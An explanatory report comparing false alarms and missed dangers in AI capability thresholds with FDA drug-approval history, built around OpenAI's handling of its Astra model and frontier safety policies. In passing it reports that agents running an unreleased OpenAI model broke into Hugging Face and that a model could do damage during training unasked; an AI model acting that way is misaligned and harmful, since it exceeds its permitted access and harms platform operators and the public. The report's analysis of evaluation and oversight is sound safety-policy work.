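# Balancing false alarms and missed dangers in AI capability thresholds, with evidence from drug approval

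## The two kinds of error in drug approval and in AI testing

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer systems or making a biological weapon. These tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations. Many developers have also set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or hold the model back. A developer using a threshold can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is treating a safe model as dangerous, and a missed danger is treating a dangerous model as safe. Drug regulators have faced much the same problem for decades in deciding whether a medicine may go on sale, and economists and political scientists have measured how they made those decisions.

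In August 2026, OpenAI had to make such a decision on incomplete results. Its unreleased model Astra had done so well on early tests of hacking ability that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached its top threshold, called Critical, the company wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026). One way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems with no human help. Without waiting for better evidence, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security rules and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent that takes actions on a computer by itself.

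If Astra had been weaker than it looked, OpenAI would have slowed its own research unnecessarily and delayed security staff who wanted to use the model to find holes in their own systems. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Many workloads were still on hold eleven days after the announcement, and monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. Astra was not the only cause, as OpenAI was also tightening its security because agents running another of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, earlier that summer. If OpenAI had instead treated Astra as just another strong model, and it really could break into well-defended systems unaided, criminals could have used it to attack a hospital or a power grid, or the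 model could have done damage during training without anyone asking it to.

In further testing, Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark for writing attacks on known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data. So it built a new benchmark from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and had experts test the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra broke both, using flaws that nobody had known about. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold, so by its own assessment the August alarm was not false. Astra still went on general release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, with stronger safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

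### Four outcomes and two sets of labels

A yes-or-no decision about a product that is either good or bad has four possible outcomes, two of which are mistakes. The table compares drugs and AI models.

| Decision | Drug whose benefits exceed its harms | Drug that is harmful or does not work | Safe model | Dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let it through | Correct approval | **Wrongful approval** | Correct clearance | **Missed danger** |
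| Hold it back | **Wrongful refusal** (or delay) | Correct refusal | **False alarm** | Correct alarm |

The comparison is imperfect. A drug that does nothing counts as a wrongful approval even if it hurts nobody, because patients pay for it and may take it in place of something that works. The table has no matching error for a useless AI model, which the market can deal with. "Hold it back" also covers a wider range of outcomes for models than for drugs. A regulator's refusal keeps a drug off the market, but Astra reached the public with extra protections even though it had crossed OpenAI's highest threshold. A false alarm about a model may therefore lead to anything from irritating safety checks to a halt in development.

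The statistical terms for these mistakes, Type I and Type II error, can have opposite meanings in drug approval and AI testing. A Type I error means rejecting a default assumption that is true, and a Type II error means failing to reject one that is false. In a drug trial, the default assumption is that the drug does not work, so a wrongful approval is a Type I error and a wrongful refusal is a Type II error. Some papers on AI start by assuming that a model is safe, so a mistaken ban is a Type I error and the release of a dangerous model is a Type II error. A reader who applies the medical rule "keep Type I errors rare" to AI could end up recommending the opposite of what drug regulators do. From here on, this report uses only the plain names in the table.

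### How a drug gets approved

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) uses the term "approval regulation" for rules under which a regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Drug approval is one example, run in the United States by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company tests a new molecule on animals and then on people. Phase I trials check for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase II and Phase III trials test whether the drug is safe and works in patients with the disease. The company submits the results in a large dossier, and the regulator approves or rejects the drug. After approval, the regulator can still ask for more trials, change the label or pull the drug from sale.

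From 1938, American law required a manufacturer to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked, and the drug could go on sale if the agency raised no objection in time. In 1957 a West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative, and many women took it for nausea in early pregnancy. By the usual estimate, more than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations, often of the arms and legs. The FDA did not approve the drug at the time because one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the manufacturer for better safety data. Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled studies and required the FDA to actively approve a drug before it could be sold.

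The best-known part of the law required proof that a drug was effective, but thalidomide was wrongly approved because it was unsafe. It did work as a sedative, so a test of effectiveness alone would not have stopped it. The drug's later history also complicates the table. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, under strict rules to keep it away from pregnant women. For both thalidomide and Astra, whether an approval is wrongful can depend on who will use the product and what safeguards protect the people it could harm.

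A drug's effectiveness has to be shown in a trial, and trial results depend partly on luck, so statisticians have agreed on how much luck to tolerate. By convention, they set the one-sided significance level at 2.5%, which gives a drug with no effect a 2.5% chance of passing. They also choose the number of patients so that the trial has a power of 80 to 90%, which is the chance that a drug passes if it works as well as its maker assumes. If 1,000 drugs with no effect and 1,000 that work as well as assumed each went through one such trial, about 25 of the ineffective drugs would pass and 100 to 200 of the effective ones would fail. Under this convention, an effective drug is therefore four to eight times as likely to fail as an ineffective one is to pass.

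For decades the FDA usually asked for two successful trials, which tilts the balance further toward keeping out worthless drugs. A worthless drug passes both only about once in 1,600 attempts (2.5% of 2.5%). But a good drug fails at least one of them 19% of the time if each trial has 90% power, and 36% of the time if each has 80% power.

None of these figures covers rare side effects. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 10,000, there is about a 74% chance that no cases will appear among 3,000 trial patients. This is much of the reason regulators keep monitoring a drug after they approve it.

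Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the drug approval model would transfer easily to AI. A molecule is a well-defined thing to regulate, and the regulator sees the trials on roughly the same schedule as the company does. Most of what can go wrong with a drug is also known in advance. Toxicologists have studied liver damage, for example, so thoroughly that reviewers can assign probabilities to it. With advanced AI, the product is harder to define, and it is harder still to list the harms, let alone estimate their probabilities. These are serious objections to copying the institution, but they matter less for comparing the two kinds of error, because any institution that makes yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence will make both.

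### How capability thresholds work

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published safety policies. It describes capability thresholds as points at which specific abilities "would pose severe risk and require new mitigations". Most of the policies name some dangerous abilities, describe a worrying level of each, and commit the developer to act when a model reaches that level.

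OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy behind the Astra decision, is a fairly typical case. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives someone with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process of making a threat without human help once connected to laboratory equipment. At High, OpenAI must have suitable security while it develops the model and strong safeguards before it releases it. At Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked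 out what safeguards Critical would require, and the framework required it to halt development until it had. In effect, OpenAI wrote the standard while Astra was on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the whole document.

The other leading developers have also been revising their policies. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. The company had built the framework around Critical Capability Levels, and it announced in an update to a post on the framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) that it was adding a new kind, Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and had amended it three times by the end of May.

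The company makes the decision in nearly all these cases. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. Anthropic (2026) has given some power to an outside body, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which since April has been able to ask for external review of the company's risk reports. This is still far less power than the FDA has over drug approval. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, complain of companies "checking their own homework" and call for independent auditors with access to confidential information. Who decides matters for the balance of errors because a developer bears the losses from most false alarms itself, while a missed danger may mostly harm other people.

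*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from compute thresholds and risk thresholds. A compute threshold is based on the number of calculations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Anyone can check this number early, but it reveals little about what the model can do, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models for a closer look. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. American aviation rules, for example, allow failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. This is the most principled kind of threshold but the hardest to apply to AI, because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. A capability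 threshold, which is based on what a model can do, falls between the other two. Koessler and colleagues suggest that developers decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which abilities would push risk past that limit, and then test for those abilities.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) call capability an "(imperfect) proxy for risk" in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, and a test score is an imperfect proxy for capability. A model that scores above the threshold can still do little harm if it has good safeguards, while one that scores below it can become dangerous when someone combines it with a specialised tool. So even a perfect test of capability would leave some false alarms and missed dangers.

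AI companies' safety policies contain few of the numbers that a reader used to drug trials would expect. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the policies of twelve companies from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on whether their capability thresholds are quantitative. Typical wording is "meaningful uplift", with no indication of how much help is meaningful. No company scored above 10% for putting numbers on how well its safeguards against misuse must work, such as a maximum share of attempts that may get past them. No company stated its tolerance for risk as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI does part of this by defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it doesn't say what chance of such harm it would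 accept. Stelling and colleagues graded the documents, not the companies' conduct, and companies may use stricter figures internally. Several policies, including Anthropic's, have also changed since. Even so, one of their examples is troubling, because xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, included specific thresholds in a draft of its policy but left them out of the final version of August 2025. The company's Grok 4 model, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's figures for hacking.

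Some thresholds do include numbers, mostly those for AI research. OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research includes a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. But a number does not always make a threshold clear. Anthropic's February policy referred to AI doubling the rate of progress, and readers pointed out that this could mean twice the progress in AI abilities or twice the output per researcher. Anthropic settled on progress in abilities less than six weeks later. It has also found it hard to rule out that a model has crossed one of its thresholds.

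The Critical threshold for hacking that Astra met contains no number. It refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI had to judge how many counted as "many". That judgment must have involved a cutoff, a point at which the decision changes. Outsiders cannot see where it was, so they cannot work out how often the same standard would produce a false alarm or miss a danger.

### What moving the cutoff does

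In an invented example of such a calculation, 10 of 100 new models are dangerous. Safe models average 40 points on a test and dangerous ones average 55. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, so some safe models score higher than some dangerous ones. The developer picks a cutoff and treats every model above it as dangerous. On a better test, dangerous models average 70 and everything else stays the same.

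| Test | Cutoff | False alarms (of 90 safe models) | Missed dangers (of 10 dangerous models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 40 | 45 | 1 |
| Ordinary test | 50 | 14 | 3 |
| Ordinary test | 60 | 2 | 7 |
| Better test | 55 | 6 | 1 |
| Better test | 60 | 2 | 2 |

With the ordinary test, a developer has to hold back half the safe models to miss only one dangerous one. Limiting false alarms to two means releasing seven dangerous models. Moving the cutoff reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so the best cutoff depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm.

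Even a fairly good test can produce mostly false alarms. At a cutoff of 50, the ordinary test clears 84% of safe models. But because there are so many more safe models than dangerous ones, 14 of the 21 models it flags are safe. A developer who sees many false alarms may conclude that the cutoff is too low, even though it could be correct.

The better test reduces both kinds of error. With one dangerous model missed, it raises 6 false alarms, compared with 45 for the ordinary test. The tests differ in separating power, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. It is 1.5 for the ordinary test and 3 for the better one.

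The same measure applies to drug trials. A significance level of 2.5% puts the cutoff 1.96 standard deviations above the average result for a worthless drug, and a power of 90% puts it 1.28 standard deviations below the average for a drug that works as hoped. The separating power is the sum of the two, about 3.2. At 80% power it is 2.8. Drug statisticians achieve this separation by enrolling enough patients, and going from 80% to 90% power takes about a third more patients.

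However, more patients usually mean a longer or more expensive trial, and a good drug helps nobody outside the trial until it is approved. Wrongly delaying a drug is one of the two errors, so gathering better evidence has a downside even when it leads to the right answer. OpenAI needed 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a verdict on Astra. During that time, it could limit the damage from a wrong guess because the model was still inside the company.

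## The view that regulators are too cautious because no one sees the victims of delay

Many economists who have studied the FDA think it approves drugs too slowly, and they tend to give the same explanation. Reporters can find and name the people an approved drug injures, but when people die while a good drug is waiting for approval, nobody can say which of them it would have saved. Because of this asymmetric visibility, officials get the blame for wrongful approvals and hardly any for wrongful refusals, so they protect themselves by delaying. Opponents of AI regulation now use the same argument against proposals to require government approval before companies release a new model.

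### Why officials would delay

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, by the economists Daniel Klein and Alexander Tabarrok, illustrates the argument with an imaginary boy called Tommy. If a new drug makes Tommy gravely ill, television crews film him in his hospital bed, and when he dies his parents give interviews. The FDA officials who approved the drug get some of the blame. Nobody can sue them for negligence, but a congressional hearing can ruin their careers. If Tommy dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents and his doctor have probably never heard of the drug. In FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), Tabarrok wrote that people who die this way lie "in an invisible graveyard".

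Klein and Tabarrok would accept more wrongful approvals by the FDA, and hundreds more deaths from them, if faster approval also saved thousands of people who would otherwise die waiting. They acknowledge that officials do face some criticism for delay when patients are as well organised as those with AIDS were.

The strongest testimony for this view comes from Henry Miller, a doctor who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994. In the early 1980s, his team reviewed human insulin made with genetic engineering. The average review then took more than two and a half years, but the team was ready to recommend approval after four months. Miller's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign. If anything went wrong, he said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". The supervisor reasoned just as proponents of this view would expect, but the insulin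 is a weak example of delay because the FDA approved it in October 1982, about five months after the manufacturer applied.

*The FDA's Dr. Nos* (Cohrssen and Miller, 2016) describes Richard Pazdur, who had run the FDA's cancer drug group since 1999 and whom many people saw as an obstacle to new treatments. In 2012 his wife developed ovarian cancer. Pazdur began to call himself a "regulatory advocate", and approval times for cancer drugs fell. The story suggests that an official behaves differently once he can see the patients waiting for treatment. However, Congress also created a faster route for promising drugs in 2012, so the timing alone cannot show what changed the group's behaviour.

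There is better evidence that Congress punished the FDA only for mistaken approvals. In 1974, FDA Commissioner Alexander Schmidt told senators that his agency could not find any hearing in its history that had investigated a failure to approve a drug. He said that hearings criticising approvals had been so frequent over the previous ten years that the FDA had not tried to count them. The political scientist David Seidman quoted this testimony in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977).

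One of these hearings concerned the heart drug propranolol, which the FDA approved in 1974 for angina, the chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart. A House subcommittee accused the agency of breaking the law by approving the drug without enough good trials, although the agency had 13 well-controlled studies to support the decision. The pharmacologist William Wardell, in *More Regulation or Better Therapies?* (1979), considered the approval at least six years overdue. He thought experiences like this taught officials to protect themselves by following the strictest reading of their own rules.

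But the argument exaggerates how visible the victims of a bad drug are. Doctors noticed the harm from thalidomide because the injuries were unusual and appeared within months. If a drug slightly raises the risk of heart attacks, no family can tell whether it caused a particular death. Nor can anyone identify the patients who died because they took a useless drug instead of one that worked. Some harms also take decades to appear. The hormone DES, which doctors gave to pregnant women, caused cancers in some of their daughters nearly a generation later. Seidman saw that the same bias could make the public too careless as well as too careful, since people will spend almost anything to rescue a trapped miner but comparatively little for each life that better mine safety would save.

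### Whether mistakes correct themselves

Defenders of this view also argue that wrongful approvals are more likely to be corrected than wrongful refusals. Once a drug is on sale, doctors see how their patients respond and researchers run further studies, so they eventually identify a bad drug. When the FDA turns a drug down, nobody takes it and no new evidence appears. Tabarrok concluded that wrongful refusals are almost never corrected. He added that refusing good drugs makes companies less willing to pay for research, while even a mistaken approval rewards it. For these reasons, he and Klein want regulators to worry more about wrongful refusals than a simple count of victims would suggest.

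Several of the worst drug disasters show how slow the correction can be. In *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985), Gieringer collected the major accidents since 1950, though he thought the FDA far too strict. In the 1960s an unusually concentrated asthma inhaler killed about 3,500 children, mainly in Britain and other countries outside the United States. Doctors had linked the drug to deaths by 1964, but the first public warnings came three years later. In Japan, a diarrhoea medicine called clioquinol crippled or blinded thousands of people over more than a decade before the government banned it.

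The heart drug practolol went on sale in Britain in 1970 under the name Eraldin. More than 250,000 people had used it by the time Parliament debated it in 1976 (Hansard, 1976). It damaged some patients' eyes and skin, and in others it thickened the lining of the abdomen. The first reports of harm appeared in 1973, but the drug stayed in general use until 1975. In *Testing times*, the sociologists John Abraham and Courtney Davis blame regulators who allowed drugs onto the market knowing that their safety was uncertain, but wanted certainty before withdrawing them. Use after approval produced the evidence against practolol, but about a thousand people were hurt in the process.

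Regulators can also learn about a drug after refusing it, so it is an exaggeration to say that a refusal produces no evidence. The company can run another trial and apply again, and other countries may approve the drug. The United States learned from births in Europe that thalidomide causes birth defects. Gieringer suspected that the FDA would eventually have approved it without the European reports, because 13 of 22 later animal experiments failed to reveal the danger. But a regulator can learn from another country's experience only if that country approves the drug first.

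### What happened after the 1962 law

The most influential attempt to measure the harm caused by caution is a 1973 study by Sam Peltzman, a Chicago school economist. He asked what consumers had gained and lost from the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, the 1962 law that required companies to prove their drugs worked.

To estimate the gain, Peltzman needed to know how much money people had wasted on useless drugs. He reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors with exaggerated claims, demand for a new drug should fall as doctors learned how well it worked. Using prices and market shares, he estimated demand for new drugs shortly after launch and again four years later. Before 1962 the two estimates were nearly the same, so he concluded there had been little waste for the law to prevent.

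To estimate the loss, Peltzman counted the new drugs that reached the market. Companies introduced an average of 42 drugs with a new active ingredient each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He attributed the fall to the law. He also argued that the law left doctors knowing less about new drugs, by restricting what companies could claim, and raised the prices of existing drugs, by reducing competition.

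As Seidman reports the results, consumers saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs. They lost $300–400 million a year from the smaller flow of drugs and information, and another $50 million from weaker competition, for a net loss of $250–350 million a year. Peltzman was less sure about safety, but he thought Americans would probably be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide to get major advances sooner.

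The study soon drew criticism, including *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, a comment by McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) in the same journal. The most serious problem is that Peltzman compared the United States with its own past. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before the law took effect, and it fell in other countries too. Companies may also have become more careful because thalidomide had frightened their customers. Peltzman tried to allow for the earlier decline by modelling how companies responded to growing demand for drugs, a relationship that changed after 1962. But the timing of that change does not show that the law was the only cause. Gieringer also considered this the most important criticism, although he cited a later study by Steven Wiggins, which used only data from the 1970s and found that regulation had cut the number of new drugs by 60%.

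Peltzman's estimate of waste also works only if doctors can find out within four years that a drug is useless. Seidman pointed out that doctors learn little from experience without large controlled experiments, because many patients get better anyway and others would have got worse on any treatment. Steady demand could therefore mean either that the drugs worked or that nobody had discovered they didn't. In the second case, the law was worth more than $100 million a year.

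The FDA replied that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman answered that the agency's judgement of which drugs were important was subjective, and that an unpublished version of its list showed a decline. An economist working for a government review panel later concluded that nobody could tell from the available evidence how the law had affected consumers overall.

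Peltzman's reception in Congress strengthened the argument about invisible victims more than his numbers did. At a hearing in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson asked him to name one important drug available in Britain but not in the United States. Peltzman replied that he was no pharmacologist, and that much of the loss came from drugs that companies had never developed. Nelson called the study "totally useless", but nobody could have given him the name of a drug that was never developed.

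Still, Peltzman's estimate concerns a law that Congress passed. Even if he was right that the law did more harm than good, this would not show that fear of blame made FDA officials too cautious in applying it, though his study is sometimes cited as evidence of that. Charles Hooper and David Henderson made a recent version of the case in the magazine Regulation (2024). They call the law a second thalidomide disaster that led to more deaths than the first.

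### The drug lag

In *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, Wardell (1973) compared the new drugs that reached patients in the two countries from 1962 to 1971. Britain was a good choice because its doctors practised to a similar standard and, in his view, the two countries had regulated drugs in much the same way before 1962. Nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States (77 and 21, out of 180, according to Time's *The Drug Lag*).

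An update Wardell described in 1979 found much the same pattern. Of the drugs approved in both countries, about twice as many had reached patients first in Britain as in the United States. The United States was the 41st country to approve lithium for mania and the 51st to approve rifampin for tuberculosis. When Wardell surveyed doctors in both countries about drugs that were unavailable in the United States, the British doctors considered them important and most of the Americans had never heard of them. This fits the claim that patients rarely find out how a delay has harmed them.

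The FDA took Wardell far more seriously than it took Peltzman. One senior official told Seidman that Wardell's work was "important", but that economic analysis was "kind of ridiculous". In 1973 the agency testified that Americans lacked no significant drug of proven value. A year later the head of its Bureau of Drugs withdrew that claim and agreed that some drugs available only abroad offered gains in safety, effectiveness or convenience.

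Heart drugs became the standard example of the lag, especially beta-blockers, which slow the heart by blocking adrenaline's effects. The FDA approved propranolol, the first beta-blocker sold in the United States, in 1968, three years after Britain did and only for limited uses. Researchers later learned that beta-blockers could also prevent second heart attacks. The FDA approved timolol for that purpose in November 1981, seven months after a large trial was published. The agency estimated that this use of timolol could save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year.

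From this, Gieringer calculated that about 4,000 to 5,800 people had died unnecessarily during those seven months. He noted that some evidence for the benefit had existed since 1974. Counting from that year, he attributed 45,000 to 70,000 deaths to the delay, several times as many as in all the major drug disasters on his list.

These numbers depend on some generous assumptions. Gieringer assumed that every suitable patient would have started taking the drug on the day the FDA approved it, but doctors had taken years to make full use of earlier drugs for high blood pressure. Propranolol was also already on sale, and doctors could legally have given it to heart attack patients. Gieringer admitted this in a footnote but replied that doctors are reluctant to prescribe drugs for unapproved uses. The larger figure also assumes that the FDA should have acted on the 1974 evidence, which was weaker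 than the trial that settled the question. The FDA also had a scientific reason for holding back other beta-blockers. According to Econlib, it feared that long-term use might cause tumours, and it ordered animal studies to find out.

Practolol was a beta-blocker too, and defenders of the FDA pointed to it as a disaster that American caution had avoided. Wardell knew the drug had harmed British patients, but still estimated that it would save at least 10,000 American lives a year if doctors gave it to the right heart attack patients. About a thousand people in Britain had been hurt. At the same rate, the United States, with about four times the population, might have had 4,000 victims over several years. On Wardell's estimate, the drug would still have been worth having. But its manufacturer never applied to sell it in the United States, so no FDA decision delayed the drug or protected Americans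 from it.

Gieringer also tried to estimate how many deaths delay caused across all drugs. He judged that new drugs had lowered the American death rate by 50 to 102 deaths per 100,000 people between 1950 and 1977. The lower figure is a fall of about 1.85 per 100,000 a year, or 3,700 fewer deaths each year than the year before in a population of 200 million. If every drug had arrived a year later, the fall in the death rate would have run a year behind, and 3,700 more people would have died each year, or 37,000 a decade. Applying this method to delays of 8 to 19 months, he estimated that 21,000 to 120,000 lives were lost per decade. He estimated that strict regulation prevented 5,000 casualties a decade, or 10,000 at most.

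Even if Gieringer was wrong by a factor of two, his calculation would still show more harm from delay than from unsafe drugs. But he counted all of the approval time as delay caused by the FDA, although any review of the applications would take some time. Most of the lives in his calculation were saved by drugs that the FDA approved before 1962, when it was still quick. He counted harm only from recognized accidents with at least 100 victims, which left out any drug that made a common disease more common without anyone noticing.

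The lag was real, and the FDA eventually admitted it. It is harder to say whether asymmetric visibility caused it. British patients who died waiting for a drug were just as anonymous as American ones, yet British regulators approved far more drugs. The lag also varied a great deal within the FDA. The agency approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, and staff told Seidman that a single official had been blocking them because he distrusted drug companies and thought there were already enough drugs. Approvals resumed after managers reorganised the division. The incentives that Klein and Tabarrok describe applied to the whole agency throughout this period, so they cannot by themselves explain this variation.

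### Paying for faster reviews

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the FDA charge drug companies a fee for each application. In return, the FDA agreed to decide on most applications by a deadline. Under the first agreement, the deadline was six months for drugs that promised a real advance and a year for the rest. The fees paid for hundreds of extra reviewers. The FDA could still refuse a drug or ask for more evidence, as long as it did so on time.

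Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (2004), found that the average approval time fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. Approval times had already been falling, so they credited the law with only about two-thirds of the improvement, most of it before 1997. By that estimate, patients got new drugs six or seven months earlier because of the law.

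In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) then asked whether the extra speed had been worth the risk. They used sales figures to estimate how much consumers and companies gained from having each drug on the market sooner. Companies gained $7–11 billion, and consumers gained $7–20 billion beyond what they paid for the drugs. The total was equivalent in value to 140,000 to 310,000 extra years of life.

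To estimate the harm, Philipson and colleagues looked at drugs that companies had submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons. Patients lost at most about 56,000 years of life to these drugs. Philipson and colleagues call this an extreme upper bound because it assumes that the law caused every withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. Even under those assumptions, the benefit was at least two and a half times the harm.

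This is the strongest number in favor of speed, but it isn't a count of people whose lives the drugs prolonged. The dollar and life-year figures match at $100,000 per year of life, so the 140,000 to 310,000 years include the drug companies' profits. Without those profits, consumers gain 70,000 to 200,000 years, which is still more than 56,000, though not by much at the low end. Like Peltzman's study, this one has the weakness of treating what people spend on a drug as a sign of how much good it does them. Its upper bound on harm also leaves out drugs that stayed on sale but turned out to have serious side effects, which were more common among those the FDA approved just before a deadline.

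The user-fee law mainly shortened the FDA's reviews and did not lower the amount of evidence a drug needed. A regulator with more staff can review the same trials sooner, so it can cut delays without letting more bad drugs through. Klein and Tabarrok believe this happened, because the share of approved drugs that companies later withdrew did not rise. If so, the law is good evidence that the FDA had been too slow, but only weak evidence that it had been asking for too much proof. Tabarrok bases the second claim on calculations by Vahid Montazerhodjat and Andrew Lo, who found that the usual standard of proof was much too strict for the deadliest diseases.

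### The case against an "FDA for AI"

The technology-policy analyst Neil Chilson made the same argument about AI in Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*. He was replying to Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, who had said that the government might require advanced models to be "proven safe" before release, "just like an FDA drug". Chilson began with the beta-blockers and the invisible graveyard, and argued that delays would do even more damage in AI. A drug treats one disease or a few, but a general-purpose model might help doctors read scans, researchers find drugs and security teams find weaknesses in software, so holding it back delays all of these uses.

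Chilson is right that the loss from delay grows with the number of uses, and Gieringer's method shows how it would add up. If a review delayed every new model by two months, users would always be two months behind. Some patients waiting for a beta-blocker had no good alternative, but people waiting for a new model can usually keep using the old one. How much they would lose therefore depends on how much better the new model is. The old one may be nearly as good for translating a medical record but much worse for finding an unknown flaw in a hospital's software. Chilson offers no estimate of the loss, and there is no AI equivalent of the study by Philipson and colleagues.

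Chilson compares the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months an AI model typically stays current. But the drug figure covers everything from discovery to approval, and the FDA's review is only the last part. A fairer comparison would use the average approval time in 2002, which was 14.2 months. Even that would be too slow for AI, since many models would be out of date before they went on sale. Chilson also writes that the FDA waited until 1978 to approve propranolol for angina, four years later than the date Wardell gives.

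The drug argument fits AI least well in who gets hurt. Most of the harm from a bad drug falls on the patients who take it, so Gieringer wanted to let people buy unapproved drugs with a clear warning on the packet. A dying patient might reasonably accept a risk that a healthy one would refuse. But Gieringer made an exception for antibiotics, because overusing them breeds resistant bacteria that can infect other people. The dangers that capability thresholds are meant to catch are similar, because they also reach people other than the user. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients never agreed to the risk, and a warning to the model's users would not have protected them.

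Mistakes may be easier to correct in AI than in medicine, at least for some models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards or switch it off within hours, whereas practolol remained in general use for about two years after the first reports of harm. But a company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, and switching a model off does not undo an attack that has already happened. A company can also keep gathering evidence about a model it holds back, as OpenAI did while testing Astra.

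Chilson also expects pre-approval to protect the biggest companies, which can afford lawyers and survive a delay, and to hurt start-ups, universities and developers who give their models away. The paperwork for drugs did grow. Seidman cites Parke-Davis, which submitted 27 pages for a product in 1938 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968. Wardell found that by 1979, as few as seven of the 36 American companies doing drug research accounted for half of the new substances the industry tested in people. He thought development costs were a particular barrier to smaller firms, but he had no comparable figure from before the 1962 law to show that regulation had concentrated the industry.

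If an AI law covered only the most capable models, most start-ups would never have to file anything, and the others would already be spending far more on computing than on compliance. Chilson's concern is more convincing for developers who publish their models for anyone to download. They cannot monitor users or cut off those who misuse a model, so a rule requiring those safeguards would keep them out whatever their size.

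The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to pre-approval mainly because it distrusts the officials who would run it. It expects them to favour politically connected companies and punish the others, which would be especially dangerous with a product that generates speech. In 2026 it argued that the US government had already created an unacknowledged licensing system by using export controls against Anthropic's newest models. It considered this worse than an FDA in one respect, because the FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, under powers defined by Congress, while the White House had given AI companies no public standard to meet and no clear way to appeal. The institute still opposes drug-style approval for AI, but it wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks and specifies what the government may do about them.

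## The view that regulators err in both directions, depending on who is watching

The FDA took years over some beta-blockers, but it approved AZT, the first drug for AIDS, in March 1987, less than four months after the manufacturer applied. Fear of blame, then, does not always make drug regulators cautious. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has tried to explain both kinds of decision with one theory. He thinks FDA officials protect the agency's reputation, and that the mistake they fear most depends on who is watching them.

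### One agency, several audiences

Carpenter developed the theory in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA, and summarised it in an interview with Pharmaceutical Executive. By an organisation's reputation he means what its audiences believe about it. The FDA's audiences include Congress, doctors, patients and drug companies, and the agency can look like a strict policeman to one and a helpful partner to another. Some care whether it makes the right decisions, and others whether it has the expertise, follows proper procedure or shows compassion. Delaying a drug for a fatal disease might protect the FDA's reputation for accuracy while ruining its reputation for compassion.

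On this theory, regulators are over-cautious when the only people watching them are looking for injuries. Klein and Tabarrok treated AIDS as an exception to their argument because the patients were so well organised. Carpenter thinks the same officials, with the same motives, were responding to a different audience.

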